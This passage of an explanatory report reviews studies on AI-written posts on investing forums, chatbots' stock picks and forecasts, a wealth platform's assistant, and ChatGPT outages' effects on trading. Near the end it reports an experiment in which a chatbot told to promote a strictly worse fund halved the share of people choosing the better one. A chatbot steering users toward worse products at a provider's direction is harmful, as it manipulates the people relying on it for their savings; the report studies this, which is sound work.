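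That figure is less impressive than it looks because nine-tenths of the test texts were AI-written, so a program that called everything AI would have scored about 90%. Most posts on a real forum are written by people, which makes false alarms more important. An independent study that Hirshleifer and colleagues cite found that, for passages of medium length or longer, GPTZero wrongly flagged at most 1% of human texts and missed at most 5% of AI texts. If it made errors at those maximum rates on 10,000 posts, 300 of them AI-written, it would correctly flag 285 AI posts and wrongly flag 97 human ones, about a quarter of all flagged posts.

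AI writing is harder to detect in short posts. Half of the WallStreetBets messages in the sample had fewer than 80 words, whereas the AI test texts were at least twice as long. Hirshleifer and colleagues excluded messages of 50 words or fewer for this reason. Random detection errors would make any link between AI posts and prices look weaker than it is. The greater danger is that the program might mistake the work of certain human writers, such as polished sales pitches, for AI text.

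### AI posts on WallStreetBets

People on WallStreetBets used AI more after others had started buying. When individual investors' net purchases of a share over three days were in the top 10% of all shares, the average probability that a new message was AI-written rose by 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points from its usual 3.6%, an increase of 44% to 55%. Among posts that started a discussion, the probability more than doubled. Covering an unfamiliar company made no difference to AI use.

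Comments on WallStreetBets also followed the mood of AI posts more closely than that of human posts. Hirshleifer and colleagues scored each text by its balance of positive and negative words. When a human post scored 0.10 higher, the comments over the next ten days scored about 0.008 higher on average, compared with 0.017 to 0.020 higher for an AI post. On Seeking Alpha, comments followed an article's mood slightly more closely than WallStreetBets comments followed AI posts, whether or not AI had written the article. The comparison between the sites is rough because their scores come from different word lists, but it suggests that AI posts raised agreement on WallStreetBets to about the level already normal on Seeking Alpha.

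In the week after a day with at least one AI post about a share, the odds that the share would have its best day in about a month were also 18% higher. The odds of a jump that also ranked among the most extreme in the market were 44% higher, which would raise a 5% chance to 7%. Trading volume was also higher, and volatility probably was too.

These estimates rest on few cases, because AI posts appeared on only roughly 1,200 (about 0.18%) of the 687,000 share-day combinations that Hirshleifer and colleagues studied. The odds of an extreme jump were also about 15% higher after human posts, though that figure could easily be due to chance. Both estimates are too imprecise to firmly separate the effect of AI posts from that of human posts. Optimism in AI posts on WallStreetBets also did not predict returns in either of the next two weeks.

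### AI articles on Seeking Alpha

Authors on Seeking Alpha used AI more where research was harder. They were 22% more likely to use it when writing about a company for the first time in six months, and AI use was also higher for companies with little news or analyst coverage. Heavy buying by individual investors made no difference to AI use.

The articles appear to have been more useful. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in an article's optimism predicted a five-day return 0.35 percentage points higher if AI had written the article than if a person had. They found no statistically significant reversal in the following five days, and concluded that the AI articles contained information that prices had not yet absorbed.

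The 0.35 points is the difference between the returns that followed optimism in AI articles and in human articles. Optimism in human articles was followed by returns 0.15 points lower, so the gain after an equally optimistic AI article was about 0.20 points. The same calculation for the second week gives a loss of about 0.20 points, which would cancel the gain, but that estimate is too imprecise to establish a reversal or rule one out.

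Other results support the more favourable reading. On days with AI articles, individual investors' order imbalance better predicted returns over the next week. In the following days, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed by about 5%, which suggests that dealers were less worried about trading with better-informed investors. Disagreement among comments under AI articles was also about 10% lower.

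Extreme price jumps were less likely after Seeking Alpha articles, but the reduction was about the same for human-written and AI-written articles. The platform's articles in general, or the kind of company they cover, explain the reduction better than AI authorship does.

### Excitement as a common cause

All of these results are associations, because people chose when to use AI. This is a serious problem for the WallStreetBets results, because heavy buying came before the AI posts, so excitement about a share could have caused both the posts and the later price jumps.

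An invented example shows how this could happen even if the posts had no effect. Suppose a share is exciting on 100 days out of 1,000. On an exciting day, there is a 10% chance of an AI post and a 20% chance that a jump will follow. On a quiet day, the chances are 2% and 5%. On average, 28 days will have an AI post, and jumps will follow about 10% of them, compared with about 6% of the other days. The odds of a jump are therefore almost 70% higher after an AI post.

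Hirshleifer and colleagues accounted for much of this by controlling for the number of posts about the share, recent news, earnings announcements, and the past month's return and volatility. But their listed controls for the price-jump tests do not include the recent surge in individual buying, even though that surge predicts AI use. They also could not observe excitement on other platforms. A chatbot outage would allow a cleaner test.

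### Moderation or audience?

Hirshleifer and colleagues think the contrast between the platforms comes from their editing, users, incentives and customs. Seeking Alpha's editors may have filtered out poor AI articles, while nobody filtered posts on WallStreetBets. But Seeking Alpha's wealthier and more experienced readers might have ignored bad articles even without editors. Because the platforms differ in all these respects at once, comparing the two cannot separate the effects of each difference.

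Seeking Alpha's ban on AI-written articles might have helped researchers study their effects, because it changed one rule while the audience stayed much the same. However, AI articles then became too rare to study. Most of the patterns in who used AI and how commenters responded come from before the ban.

In the course *Social media and finance*, Cookson reports that sentiment on StockTwits became a better predictor of returns after the site allowed longer messages, but that the influx of new users around the GameStop rally then eliminated this predictive power. Since the users were much the same before and after the change in message length, the site's design and its mix of users probably both matter. Neither change involved editors reviewing posts before publication, so the value of such moderation is still untested.

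## What chatbots tell investors to buy

A chatbot answers investors one at a time and in private, but it may lead thousands of them to buy the same share. Whether that happens depends on how similar its answers are and how often people act on them. Most researchers have studied the similarity, because anyone can question a chatbot and record its picks. Measuring how often people act on the answers requires records of what they bought after each conversation, which are much harder to get.

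### Daily picks from four chatbots

In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) had ChatGPT 5.0 and 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast recommend shares for household investors every day. They began in August 2025 and continued for nearly a year, according to *AI managed household portfolios*, a summary of the study. Because the researchers collected the picks day by day, the models could not have learned the outcomes in training.

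ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) reports that all four chatbots recommended only a small number of holdings. An investor who owns shares in only a few companies can lose a lot from a single failed product or lawsuit, a risk that mostly averages out across hundreds of companies. The picks leaned towards large companies, many of them in technology, whose share prices had recently risen. They also leaned towards companies with a low book-to-market ratio, meaning that their accounting value is small compared with their stock market value.

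Media attention to a company had the strongest influence on the picks, so four models built by four different firms had an input in common. If journalists write a lot about one chip maker this week, all four chatbots become more likely to name it. Attention influenced Robinhood's users in the same way, so a chatbot may send people to shares they would have noticed anyway. Chatbots could also help complete a feedback loop in which a share rises, journalists cover the rise, chatbots recommend the share and their users push it higher. The study could not test this because its portfolios were hypothetical and led to no purchases.

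Chatbots' tendency to recommend large companies would weaken such a loop. If a million people each put $500 into a recommended share, the total of $500 million would be 0.05% of the value of a $1 trillion company, but half the value of a $1 billion company.

Carlin and colleagues also checked whether the picks beat shares of similar size, book-to-market ratio and recent performance. If a recommended share gains 12% while similar shares gain 11%, its abnormal return is 1%. The chatbots' portfolios did not earn abnormal returns statistically distinguishable from zero, whether the researchers held the shares or traded them actively. Consulting these models might have raised r, the correlation between investors' errors, without lowering s, the size of each error. But the test is not very sensitive. If luck alone typically moves such a concentrated portfolio 15 percentage points above or below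 similar shares in a year, one year of data is too little to detect a true advantage of 5 points.

*Biased Echoes*, a set of four studies by Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann published in *PLOS ONE* in 2025, found similar risks. The language models recommended portfolios that were riskier on all five measures: concentration in one country, concentration in one industry, trend-chasing, reliance on active choices instead of index funds, and fees. Instructions designed to remove the biases only partly worked.

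### Forecasts that extend past trends

A chatbot could also amplify sentiment by expecting recent returns to continue. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* with records from Forcerank, a website that ran weekly contests until 2018. Players ranked ten shares by how well they expected them to do over the next week. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rank the shares in 1,283 of these contests. They gave it each share's returns for the previous 12 weeks but not the company's name, so that it could not recall what had happened next.

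GPT-4o, like the human players, ranked shares higher if they had done well lately and gave the most weight to the latest weeks. But shares that did well one week tended to do slightly worse the next, so the model's rankings were negatively related to how the shares then performed. The model ranked shares in the same way when Chen and colleagues showed it price charts, when they relabelled the numbers as changes in cash flow, and when they used simulated data in which gains tended to follow losses.

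The human players reacted more strongly to losses than to gains, while GPT-4o put extra weight on recent gains, a difference that matters for bubbles.

GPT-4o's forecasts were also too optimistic. Chen and colleagues gave it ten years of monthly returns for each of 500 randomly chosen cases and asked it to forecast the next month's return. The past returns averaged 1.38% a month and the returns that followed averaged 1.12%, but the forecasts averaged 2.0%. They also asked for a range that should contain the actual return 80% of the time, but it did so in only about 69% of cases. Most of the misses were returns above the range, so GPT-4o underestimated how often a share would rise sharply, even though its forecasts were too high on average.

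These forecasts could add to a feedback loop in prices if users ask about shares that have just risen, are told that the rise will probably continue, and buy. Suppose each 1% rise leads chatbot users to buy enough to lift the price another 0.05%. On its own, this turns a 1% rise into about 1.05%. But if momentum traders already add 0.5% for each 1%, the chatbot users raise g in the earlier arithmetic from 0.5 to 0.55, and the total rise goes from 2% to 2.22%. The same buying by chatbot users therefore adds about four times as much to the rise when momentum traders are already this active. Nobody has measured the real figure for chatbot users.

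Asking a second model would offer little protection if both models make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues repeated a separate test, in which the models forecast the return of the whole US market, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation with GPT-4o's forecasts was 0.74 for Claude's and 0.67 for Gemini's. If the errors of all three models were correlated at about 0.7, the formula given earlier would put the variance of their average at (1 − 0.7)/3 + 0.7 = 0.8 of one model's variance, a reduction of only a fifth.

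Better instructions helped only a little. Chen and colleagues tried asking the model to reason step by step and warning it about behavioural biases. The best method, which reduced the problem by about 30%, had GPT-4o reflect on a well-known study of investors who extend past trends and then rewrite the question for itself.

Newer models have since replaced all three and may handle such data better. The test also gave GPT-4o only numbers or charts, whereas Lopez-Lira and Tang found that models of about the same age interpreted headlines well enough to predict returns. Trading on a chatbot's advice may therefore move prices towards fundamental value when the user pastes in a news story and away from it when the user pastes in a price chart.

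### Where models disagree

Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, looked for disagreement between models over news instead of prices. They gave 2023 and 2024 headlines about US companies to models behind ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Meta's Llama and Mistral. Each model labelled each headline as good, bad or unknown for the share price over the next day, week and month, and gave a sentiment score from 0 to 100. The researchers set the models to answer as repeatably as possible, which reduces differences due to chance.

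In one example, the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a joint venture in Saudi Arabia and switched to licensing its brand there.

| Model provider | Effect on the share price the next day | Effect over the next month |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bad | Good |
| Google | Bad | Good |
| Mistral | Good | Bad |
| Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta | Good | Unknown |

A trader following the next-day answers would have bought on the answers of four models and sold on those of two. Across all the headlines, the standard deviation between providers was typically 12% to 39% of the average answer, depending on the measure and the time horizon. Cheng and colleagues also found that the models' short explanations gave different causes and effects for the same headline, and that each provider had a fairly stable style of reasoning.

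Disagreement of this kind should weaken correlated trading, and the trading data are consistent with that. When the models differed more about a company, trading volume in its shares was higher the next day, by about 4.6% for a typical (one-standard-deviation) increase in disagreement. Individual investors both bought and sold more, and their order imbalance hardly changed, whereas it should have moved if everyone had received the same advice.

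Disagreement can still push prices too high. Suppose half of investors think a share is worth $12 and half think it is worth $8. If the pessimists cannot easily short it, they stay out, and the optimists set a price close to $12. The price should then drift down as the facts emerge. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that shares on which the models disagreed more returned about 0.12% less over the rest of the following week. Ambiguous news would also divide human readers, so the models may partly reflect disagreement that existed without them. But the link between the models' disagreement and lower returns was 67% weaker during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that investors' use of chatbots accounts for some of the link.

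Differences between the models' advice do much less to spread out trades if most investors ask the same model. Cheng and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2025 that ChatGPT had 59.7% of US chatbot users, Copilot 14.4%, Gemini 13.5%, Perplexity 6.2% and Claude 3.2%. On those figures, two users picked at random would use the same chatbot about 40% of the time, and in nine out of ten of those cases it would be ChatGPT.

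Models also trade differently from one another in contests. In Alpha Arena, language models given identical instructions traded cryptocurrency in different ways and finished with very different results. The investment firm Elm Wealth (2026) had four models bet on shares and bonds after seeing the same headlines. Over ten rounds, Claude turned an imaginary $1 million into about $2.6 million on average. ChatGPT came second, Grok roughly broke even and Gemini lost a lot of its money.

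Final results exaggerate how much the models disagreed, because results also depend on the size of the bets. Claude's average bet on shares was 10.8 times its wealth. If one trader bets twice its wealth on a rise and another bets ten times its wealth, a 5% fall costs the first 10% of its wealth and the second 50%. Their results are very different, but their orders pushed the price in the same direction. To judge whether models would trade together, a researcher needs the direction and timing of each trade.

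### How much the answer depends on who asks

A single model can recommend different investments to different people, because they tell it different things. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, asked 32 language models for portfolios for 64 invented investors who differed in experience, gender, home country and attitudes to risk and sustainability. The models generally adjusted the amount of risk to the investor, and larger models adjusted more. Some results were consistent with home bias, the habit of investing too much in one's own country. Home bias leads investors in different countries to buy different assets, but makes the investments of people within a country more alike.

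Answers in real conversations also vary. In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025) examined questions about shares that users had put to one of China's largest chatbots. The data contain more than 1.7 million such questions, according to HEC Paris, the business school where one of the researchers works. Differences between users explained most of the variation in the answers. This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot gives everyone the same tip, although answers can differ in tone and detail and still name the same company.

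Ecker and colleagues also found that the overall sentiment of the answers about a share rose and fell with its abnormal return on the same day. The answers may have moved prices, but a chatbot that can look up the news will also give more positive answers about a share that has already jumped.

### Advice that confirms what people already think

A chatbot can adapt so closely to its user that it repeats the user's own opinion. In *The Double-Edged Mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 374 people made investment decisions for real rewards. Some could use a chatbot, some a search engine, and others had no extra source of information. Access to the chatbot made people more likely to enter the stock market and to stay invested. It also strengthened confirmation-seeking, the habit of looking for information that supports one's existing views.

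The two findings have different consequences for prices. Many people who keep all their savings in cash would probably gain from owning some shares, so wider participation can be an improvement even if everyone joins at once. Confirmation-seeking works more like the echo chambers on StockTwits and would prolong optimism where most users start out optimistic.

### What users of one platform bought

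If chatbots mostly echoed their users, people who started using one should have kept investing as before. Baldinger (2026) tested this in *Generative AI and Retail Investment* with data from Mezzi, a US wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Baldinger could see users' questions and the assistant's answers, as well as users' trades and holdings. Gupta (2026), who supervises Baldinger's doctorate, reports in *Your Portfolio on AI* that the data include about 70,000 question-and-answer pairs and several years of trading in all the accounts users had linked, including those at other firms.

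The assistant often recommended funds to users who had not asked about them. Users asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their questions, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of its answers. When the user named no particular share, about 90% of its recommendations to buy were for funds, mostly index funds, which hold all the shares in a list such as the S&P 500 and charge low fees. After 36% of the answers that recommended a purchase, the user bought the recommended investment within ten trading days. This figure overstates the assistant's influence because some users would have bought the same thing anyway.

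People started using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger could isolate its influence by comparing users with people who had not yet adopted it, much as Hong and colleagues compared funds on and off the Chinese apps. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose index funds start at 33% of purchases in both groups, then rise to 42% among new users but only to 34.4% among people who have not yet tried the assistant. The second group's 1.4-point rise reflects other influences, such as market news. Subtracting it from the first group's 9-point rise leaves an estimated effect of 7.6 points.

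Baldinger found that adoption raised index funds' share of new purchases, relative to individual shares, by 7.6 percentage points, or about 23% of its earlier level. The change appeared in the month of adoption and was still there nine months later. The shares and funds people bought also had 11% to 14% less company-specific risk and lower fees.

Baldinger also calculated the return loss, which is the expected return an investor gives up by holding a poorly diversified portfolio instead of a well-diversified one with the same risk. The loss fell by 43 basis points on average, or $430 a year on a $100,000 portfolio, and by 101 basis points for the least diversified investors. These are expected gains from a financial model, and actual returns over a few months could easily differ.

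A weakness of this design is that people may start using an assistant just when they decide to tidy up their finances. Users had not been moving into index funds before they adopted the assistant, but that doesn't rule out a decision made in the same month. Gupta describes a second test that deals with this problem better. In December 2025 Mezzi changed the standing instructions that its assistant receives before each question so that they encouraged it to recommend specific investments. The company withdrew the change in January 2026.

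| Instructions to the assistant | Answers that recommended buying a specific investment | Change in funds' share of purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 18% | |
| Encouraged specific recommendations | 33% | Up 8 points |
| Change withdrawn | 6% | Down 8 points |

Users did not choose when this happened, so their own plans cannot explain it. Seasonal habits could still explain it, because many people rearrange their savings at the end of the year. But the two tests share few weaknesses and have nearly the same result, so the assistant itself probably changed what people bought.

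Answers that referred to the user's own holdings were the most persuasive. Gupta reports a strong link between these references and whether users followed the advice, but no detectable effect from other personal details. An ordinary chatbot that has no information about its user's portfolio may therefore be less persuasive than Mezzi's assistant.

Mezzi's users are also a selected group, since people who connect all their accounts to a wealth-management service probably care more about planning than the average small investor, and much more than someone looking for a quick profit. Baldinger worked for Mezzi as an unpaid contractor and has no financial interest in it. The Chinese financial website 中金在线 (2026) reports in *7万次对话实证研究* that she said her study is about how persuasive the models are, not whether they are good for investors.

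### Why picks in a test and purchases in an account differ

Carlin and colleagues' chatbots recommended a few fashionable shares, while Baldinger's recommended index funds. Both results can be right, because the questions were different. Carlin and colleagues wanted to learn how AI manages a portfolio of shares, so their chatbots chose shares. Mezzi's users asked about particular companies, but also about their existing holdings, retirement, taxes and the balance of their investments.

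Another study, which asked chatbots about saving and investing over a lifetime, produced advice much like Mezzi's. Taha Choukhmane, Matthew Akuzawa and Weidong Lin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Tim de Silva of Stanford had 1,000 people write their own requests for advice. They then put these to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on behalf of simulated people aged 22 to 90, according to MIT Sloan, MIT's business school. The chatbots consistently recommended saving during working life, investing heavily in diversified share funds and reducing the amount in shares after 45. They handled shocks such as unemployment less well. De Silva told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the wording of a question matters a great deal, but that newer models can partly make up for poor wording.

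According to 中金在线, Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT often told women to hold less in shares than men who wrote similar requests. Fieberg and colleagues, however, found no sign of gender discrimination when they tested invented profiles.

How chatbots affect the market as a whole therefore depends on the mix of questions investors ask, which no study has measured across all investors. The survey by Blankespoor and colleagues found that people used generative AI mainly to gather and interpret financial information. This suggests requests for hot shares are a minority, but the survey dates from 2024, and the people making those requests can still affect the market if they trade often. The Mezzi data include little information about such people, and Carlin and colleagues' data don't show whether anyone would follow the advice.

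### Is a shared move into index funds herding?

Mezzi's users moved in the same direction, and 54% of the assistant's recommendations were for one fund, the Vanguard Total Stock Market ETF (VTI), which holds only 16% of the assets in its category. Gupta thinks the preference probably comes from the models' training data, which includes posts from a large Reddit community that promotes Vanguard's index funds. If so, Reddit posts can influence investors who have never visited the site.

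Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny's measure would probably count this as herding, but it is correlated trading, because Mezzi's users were taking advice from the same source and not copying one another.

Herding into VTI is fairly harmless because the fund holds almost every share listed in the United States, in proportion to each company's size. Of every $1,000 invested, $50 goes into the shares of a company that makes up 5% of the market, and 10 cents into those of one that makes up 0.01%. These purchases therefore hardly change the price of one company relative to another. Investors who sell individual shares to buy VTI do push down the prices of those shares, but if attention had made them too expensive, the selling moves their prices towards fundamental value.

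Index-fund buyers make fewer mistakes about single companies, so s falls, but they still share a view of the whole market. They all hold more US shares, so if US shares as a whole are too expensive, they are all wrong together. The concentration in VTI adds little to that danger and affects Vanguard's competitors far more than share prices, because rival funds that track the entire US market own almost the same companies.

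Gupta's longer-term worry is mode collapse, the tendency of models to give everyone the same answer. This can be harmless while the advice is sound, but bad advice would spread just as easily. Mezzi's change of instructions shows how quickly that could happen. The company edited one piece of text, and what its users bought shifted by 8 points and then back. Baldinger warns that a change of model or provider could hurt investors. Choukhmane expects companies to try to get favourable material about themselves into training data, and de Silva thinks the models' designers may have an incentive to promote certain products.

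An experiment with 3,700 people suggests that users would be slow to notice bad advice from a chatbot. They chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When researchers told a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%, according to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026). Telling people that the bank behind the chatbot would profit from their choice made no difference.

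## What happened to trading when ChatGPT went down

Mezzi's records link a chatbot's answers to purchases, but only for one platform's users. To look for effects on the whole market, researchers have studied ChatGPT outages, which affect all its users at once. The two main studies both found less trading and smaller price swings during outages. Xiaoxue He concluded that ChatGPT leads individual investors to overreact together, while Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, concluded that it helps investors trade on better information.

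### Comparing the same minutes on different days

Suppose ChatGPT fails between noon and 1 p.m. on a Thursday. Researchers can compare trading in that hour with trading in the same shares from noon to 1 p.m. on the previous five trading days. They use the same hour because trading is usually slower at lunchtime than near the open or the close. If individual investors usually make 65 trades in a share every five minutes at that time of day and make 61 during the outage, their trading has fallen by about 6%. Repeating this for outages on different dates and at different hours makes it less likely that some other event explains the fall.

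Estimates based on outages can still be wrong. Users who can't reach ChatGPT may open Gemini or Claude instead, which would make the measured effect too small. Whatever caused the outage might also affect trading directly. A cloud failure might disrupt a broker's app, and demand for ChatGPT might surge because of news that is moving the market. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of outages at 30 providers of AI and related services in 2025 and 2026. Among failures lasting an hour or more for which makers of language models gave a cause, 27% began at a cloud company they relied on and 19% came from too much demand. Most status reports gave no cause.

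He could identify the causes of 11 of the 21 outages in the 2026 study. They included database faults, software bugs and power failures at a cloud company's data centres, and none had an obvious link to the share market. The other ten remain unexplained. With so few outages, coincidence is also a serious risk, because one unusual week among the comparison days can affect the result.

### Less trading and calmer prices

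The 21 outages took place between January 2023 and December 2024 and lasted from 16 to 390 minutes of US trading time. Xiaoxue He compared trading during the outages with trading at the same times on the previous five trading days, using five-minute intervals for 2,340 stocks that individual investors trade often. This gave about 1.56 million observations.

Exchange records don't identify small investors, so the study used prices to infer which trades were theirs. US brokers often send small orders to trading firms that fill them off the exchange, at prices a fraction of a cent better than the best public price, so a purchase at $20.018 when the public price is $20.02 probably came from an individual. The method misses small orders filled at a whole cent.

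| Measure | Outages compared with the same times on earlier days |
|---|---|
| Individual investors' trading volume | 5.6% lower |
| Number of trades by individual investors | 6.3% lower |
| Share of price movement within an industry that follows one common pattern | 14.1%, against 20.8% |
| The same share for the whole market | 11.4%, against 17.0% |
| Effective spread, a measure of the cost of trading at once | 4.4% lower |
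| Price impact, measured five minutes after each trade | 15% lower |
| Volatility within five-minute intervals | 9.0% lower |
| Volatility specific to a company | 12.1% lower |
| Volatility shared by an industry | 20.6% lower |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | 27.5% lower |

The common pattern comes from principal component analysis, which finds the single combination of price moves that accounts for the most total movement. If every share in an industry always rose and fell together in fixed proportions, one pattern would account for 100% of that movement.

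According to He, the explanation is that ChatGPT is a "belief homogenizer". While it works, its users receive similar answers and make similar trades. Errors that would otherwise cancel out are then common to many users and move many stocks at once, as the theory of noise-trader risk predicts. He calls this herding, although "correlated trading" is more accurate.

The fall in trading stayed about the same size in checks that excluded days with company news, the four outages that coincided with major economic announcements, or outages shorter than half an hour. In a placebo test that dated each outage one day earlier, trading volume was 2.4% lower and the number of trades 3.6% lower. Neither figure is statistically significant, but the second is more than half the size of the fall during the real outages, so some of the decline may have begun before ChatGPT failed.

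### Did individual investors trade more alike?

If ChatGPT pushes individual investors to the same side of the market, their order imbalance should shrink when it fails. The imbalance, ignoring its direction, averaged about 29% and did not shrink during outages. It was about half a percentage point larger, a difference that could easily be chance. This was the study's most direct test of correlated trading, and it found no evidence of it.

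He relies instead on how stable the imbalance is. During outages, individual investors' balance of buying and selling varied more from one five-minute interval to the next, which could mean that they had lost a shared source of direction. But the increase was only about 1.3% of the usual level, and the balance is less stable anyway when fewer people trade. If 100 people each toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, the typical imbalance is 10%, and with 25 people it is 20%. By the same arithmetic, 6.3% fewer trades would raise the typical imbalance by about 3% even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's opinions.

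The evidence on opinions is also indirect. The study infers disagreement from trading volume, on the theory that people trade more when they disagree, and finds that disagreement rose during outages. One of its three measures subtracts market-wide trading from individual investors' trading in a share. This measure averages −1.16, so the market-wide figure is much larger. If that figure fell by 9% during outages, the measure would rise by about 0.10, close to the reported increase of 0.11, even if nobody's opinion changed. Another measure is a version of the same calculation. The third compares trading volume with the size of price moves, so it can rise because prices moved less.

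Prices moved together less during outages, but orders moved together almost as much as usual. Within industries, a common pattern explained 1.5% of the variation in individual investors' order imbalances during outages and 2.5% at other times. Across the whole market, it explained 3.0% during outages and 3.2% at other times, with no detectable difference. If shared advice were making prices move together, the change in orders should have been clearer.

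### What happened after investors sold

A price reversal would be better evidence that investors were making the same mistakes, and He's study found one after sales. When ChatGPT was working and every trade by individual investors in an interval was a sale, the price was about 0.01% lower five minutes later and about 0.2% higher after three days, compared with an interval of balanced trading. During outages, the price was about 0.3% lower three days after the same selling, so investors who sold without ChatGPT were apparently right more often.

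The evidence for a difference between outages and ordinary times is fairly weak. The study measures the difference at seven horizons, from five minutes to five days. Six of the estimates are significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce an estimate at least that large about one time in ten, and the five-day estimate is not significant. The placebo test for the day before the outages gave a larger five-day effect than the outages did.

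The results for purchases are also evidence against the herding interpretation. The study reports that outages made no significant difference to prices after purchases, but its own three-day estimate is significant at the 1% level, which makes it the most precise of the 14 estimates for purchases and sales. Heavy buying was followed by slightly higher prices when ChatGPT was working and by prices about 0.4% lower when it was down. If this result is interpreted in the same way as the one for sales, it would mean that ChatGPT improved individual investors' purchases.

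He regards sales as the cleaner test because investors can buy any share they notice but usually sell only shares they own, so a sale is more likely to result from thinking about the company. This is a reasonable argument for giving sales more weight, but it doesn't explain why purchases point the other way.

Two further results support He's interpretation more strongly. Prices can also recover after sales because buyers expect compensation for taking shares from impatient sellers. To test this explanation, He split the selling into a part that followed recent price moves, a part that continued earlier selling and a remainder. The three-day difference between outages and ordinary times was significant at the 1% level in the remainder, but not in the other two parts. The effect of outages was also weaker for companies with more reported events in the previous 30 days, as one would expect if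 chatbots gave more varied answers when they had more material. Six of the seven estimates of this difference are significant at the 5% level or better.

He also suggests why trading was cheaper during outages. Individual investors tend to trade slightly against overnight price moves, which makes it easier for others to trade. After a share had risen 1% overnight, individual investors' order imbalance was about 0.3 percentage points lower when ChatGPT was working and about 1.7 points lower during outages. ChatGPT may therefore make its users less willing to sell after a rise, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o expected recent gains to continue. But He did not have the investors' questions or account records, so the study cannot show that the people who traded differently were the ones who had lost access to ChatGPT.

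### A fall in volatility that looks too large

The 27.5% drop in market-wide volatility is the study's most striking result and the hardest to attribute to ChatGPT. Individual investors' trading fell by only about 6%, and market-wide volatility depends mostly on the largest companies, where individual investors' orders move prices least. ChatGPT also could not look up current news in early 2023, when several of the longest outages happened, which limited what it could tell users about that day's market.

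Coincidence is a plausible alternative explanation. The study has more than a million observations, but market-wide volatility is the same for every share at a given moment, so the evidence effectively comes from only 21 outages. The statistical tests allow for this by treating observations from the same day as related. But four outages account for half of the outage minutes, so a few unusual days could still strongly affect the results.

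The comparison days for the outage of 20 March 2023 were 13, 14, 16 and 17 March, the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when shares in other US banks swung violently. An ordinary day would look calm next to that week. Other outages may have had unusually calm comparison days. These differences would average out over hundreds of outages, but 21 may be too few.

The study's robustness checks don't settle the matter, because they include company and industry volatility but not market-wide volatility. Without the five outages that began by 10 a.m., the falls in overall volatility and in common price movement were no longer statistically significant. But the estimated fall in volatility was as large as before, so the loss of significance probably comes from having half as many outage minutes.

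### The same pattern as a loss of information

Cheng, Lin and Zhao studied eight outages from February to August 2023. He's list contains 11 outages in those months, so the two studies probably share many events, and their agreement on the basic pattern is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data. Cheng, Lin and Zhao measured trading by all investors, including professionals. Their university has published two figures for the fall in volume, about 10% (Chong, *Generative AI and the stock market*) and about 6% (Lee, *Accounting for AI in the stock market*).

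According to Chong, the marked decline in trading volume came about 30 minutes after ChatGPT failed, which suggests that people were using it to work through information before trading rather than to place trades. Volume fell more among professional investors than among individuals. It also fell more for companies that had published news just before or during an outage, and for companies whose shares were held by institutions that trade often.

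Price impact and the variance of returns also fell, and the 2024 working-paper version reported narrower spreads. Cheng, Lin and Zhao interpret these changes as signs of a decline in informed trading. For example, ChatGPT might help a fund find a real problem in a 100-page filing within minutes. The fund sells, and the price falls and stays down. Dealers widen their spreads when some customers may know more than they do, as they did after RavenPack rated an article as important. When ChatGPT fails, fewer customers know more than the dealers, so dealers can narrow their spreads and prices move less.

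Research on hedge funds supports this account. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimates that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 3% to 5% more a year, after adjusting for risk, than similar funds that did not, and uses ChatGPT outages as a further test of the effect. Another version of the study puts the gain at 2% to 4%. It also reports that hedge funds' use of AI made prices more efficient but at first widened the information gap between investors, which would make dealers cautious. Other kinds of fund did not benefit.

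Cheng, Lin and Zhao then looked for lasting effects on prices. They used the fall in each company's trading volume during outages to estimate how much investors relied on ChatGPT when trading its shares. Where investors relied on it more, prices better reflected the company's fundamentals in the long run. This is evidence against shared overreaction, but it is less certain than the finding that volume fell. Eight outages give only a rough estimate for any one company. Investors may also use ChatGPT most for companies with plenty of published information, whose prices could have improved for other reasons.

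### Which evidence could settle the dispute

Most of what happens to trading during an outage could mean either that ChatGPT was leading investors to the same mistakes or that it was helping them read filings better. Both kinds of trades add volume, move prices and worry dealers.

| Observation | Expected if ChatGPT spreads shared errors | Expected if ChatGPT spreads better analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
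| Volume during outages | Lower | Lower | Lower in both studies |
| Volatility, spreads and price impact during outages | Lower | Lower | Lower in both studies |
| Common price movement during outages | Lower | Lower if users mostly analyse market-wide news | Lower (He) |
| Size of individual investors' order imbalance during outages | Smaller | No clear prediction | No significant change (He) |
| Prices after trades made while ChatGPT works | Reverse | Keep their new level | Reverse after sales but not after purchases (He) |
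| Long-run link between prices and fundamentals | Weaker where use is heavier | Stronger where use is heavier | Stronger (Cheng, Lin and Zhao) |

The last two rows are the most useful, but their findings conflict, perhaps partly because the studies cover different investors. The reversal test by He tracks individual investors' orders, while Cheng, Lin and Zhao found the biggest response among professionals. Individuals could be making similar mistakes with ChatGPT while professionals use it to correct prices. If so, neither group's trades alone would show the net effect on the market.

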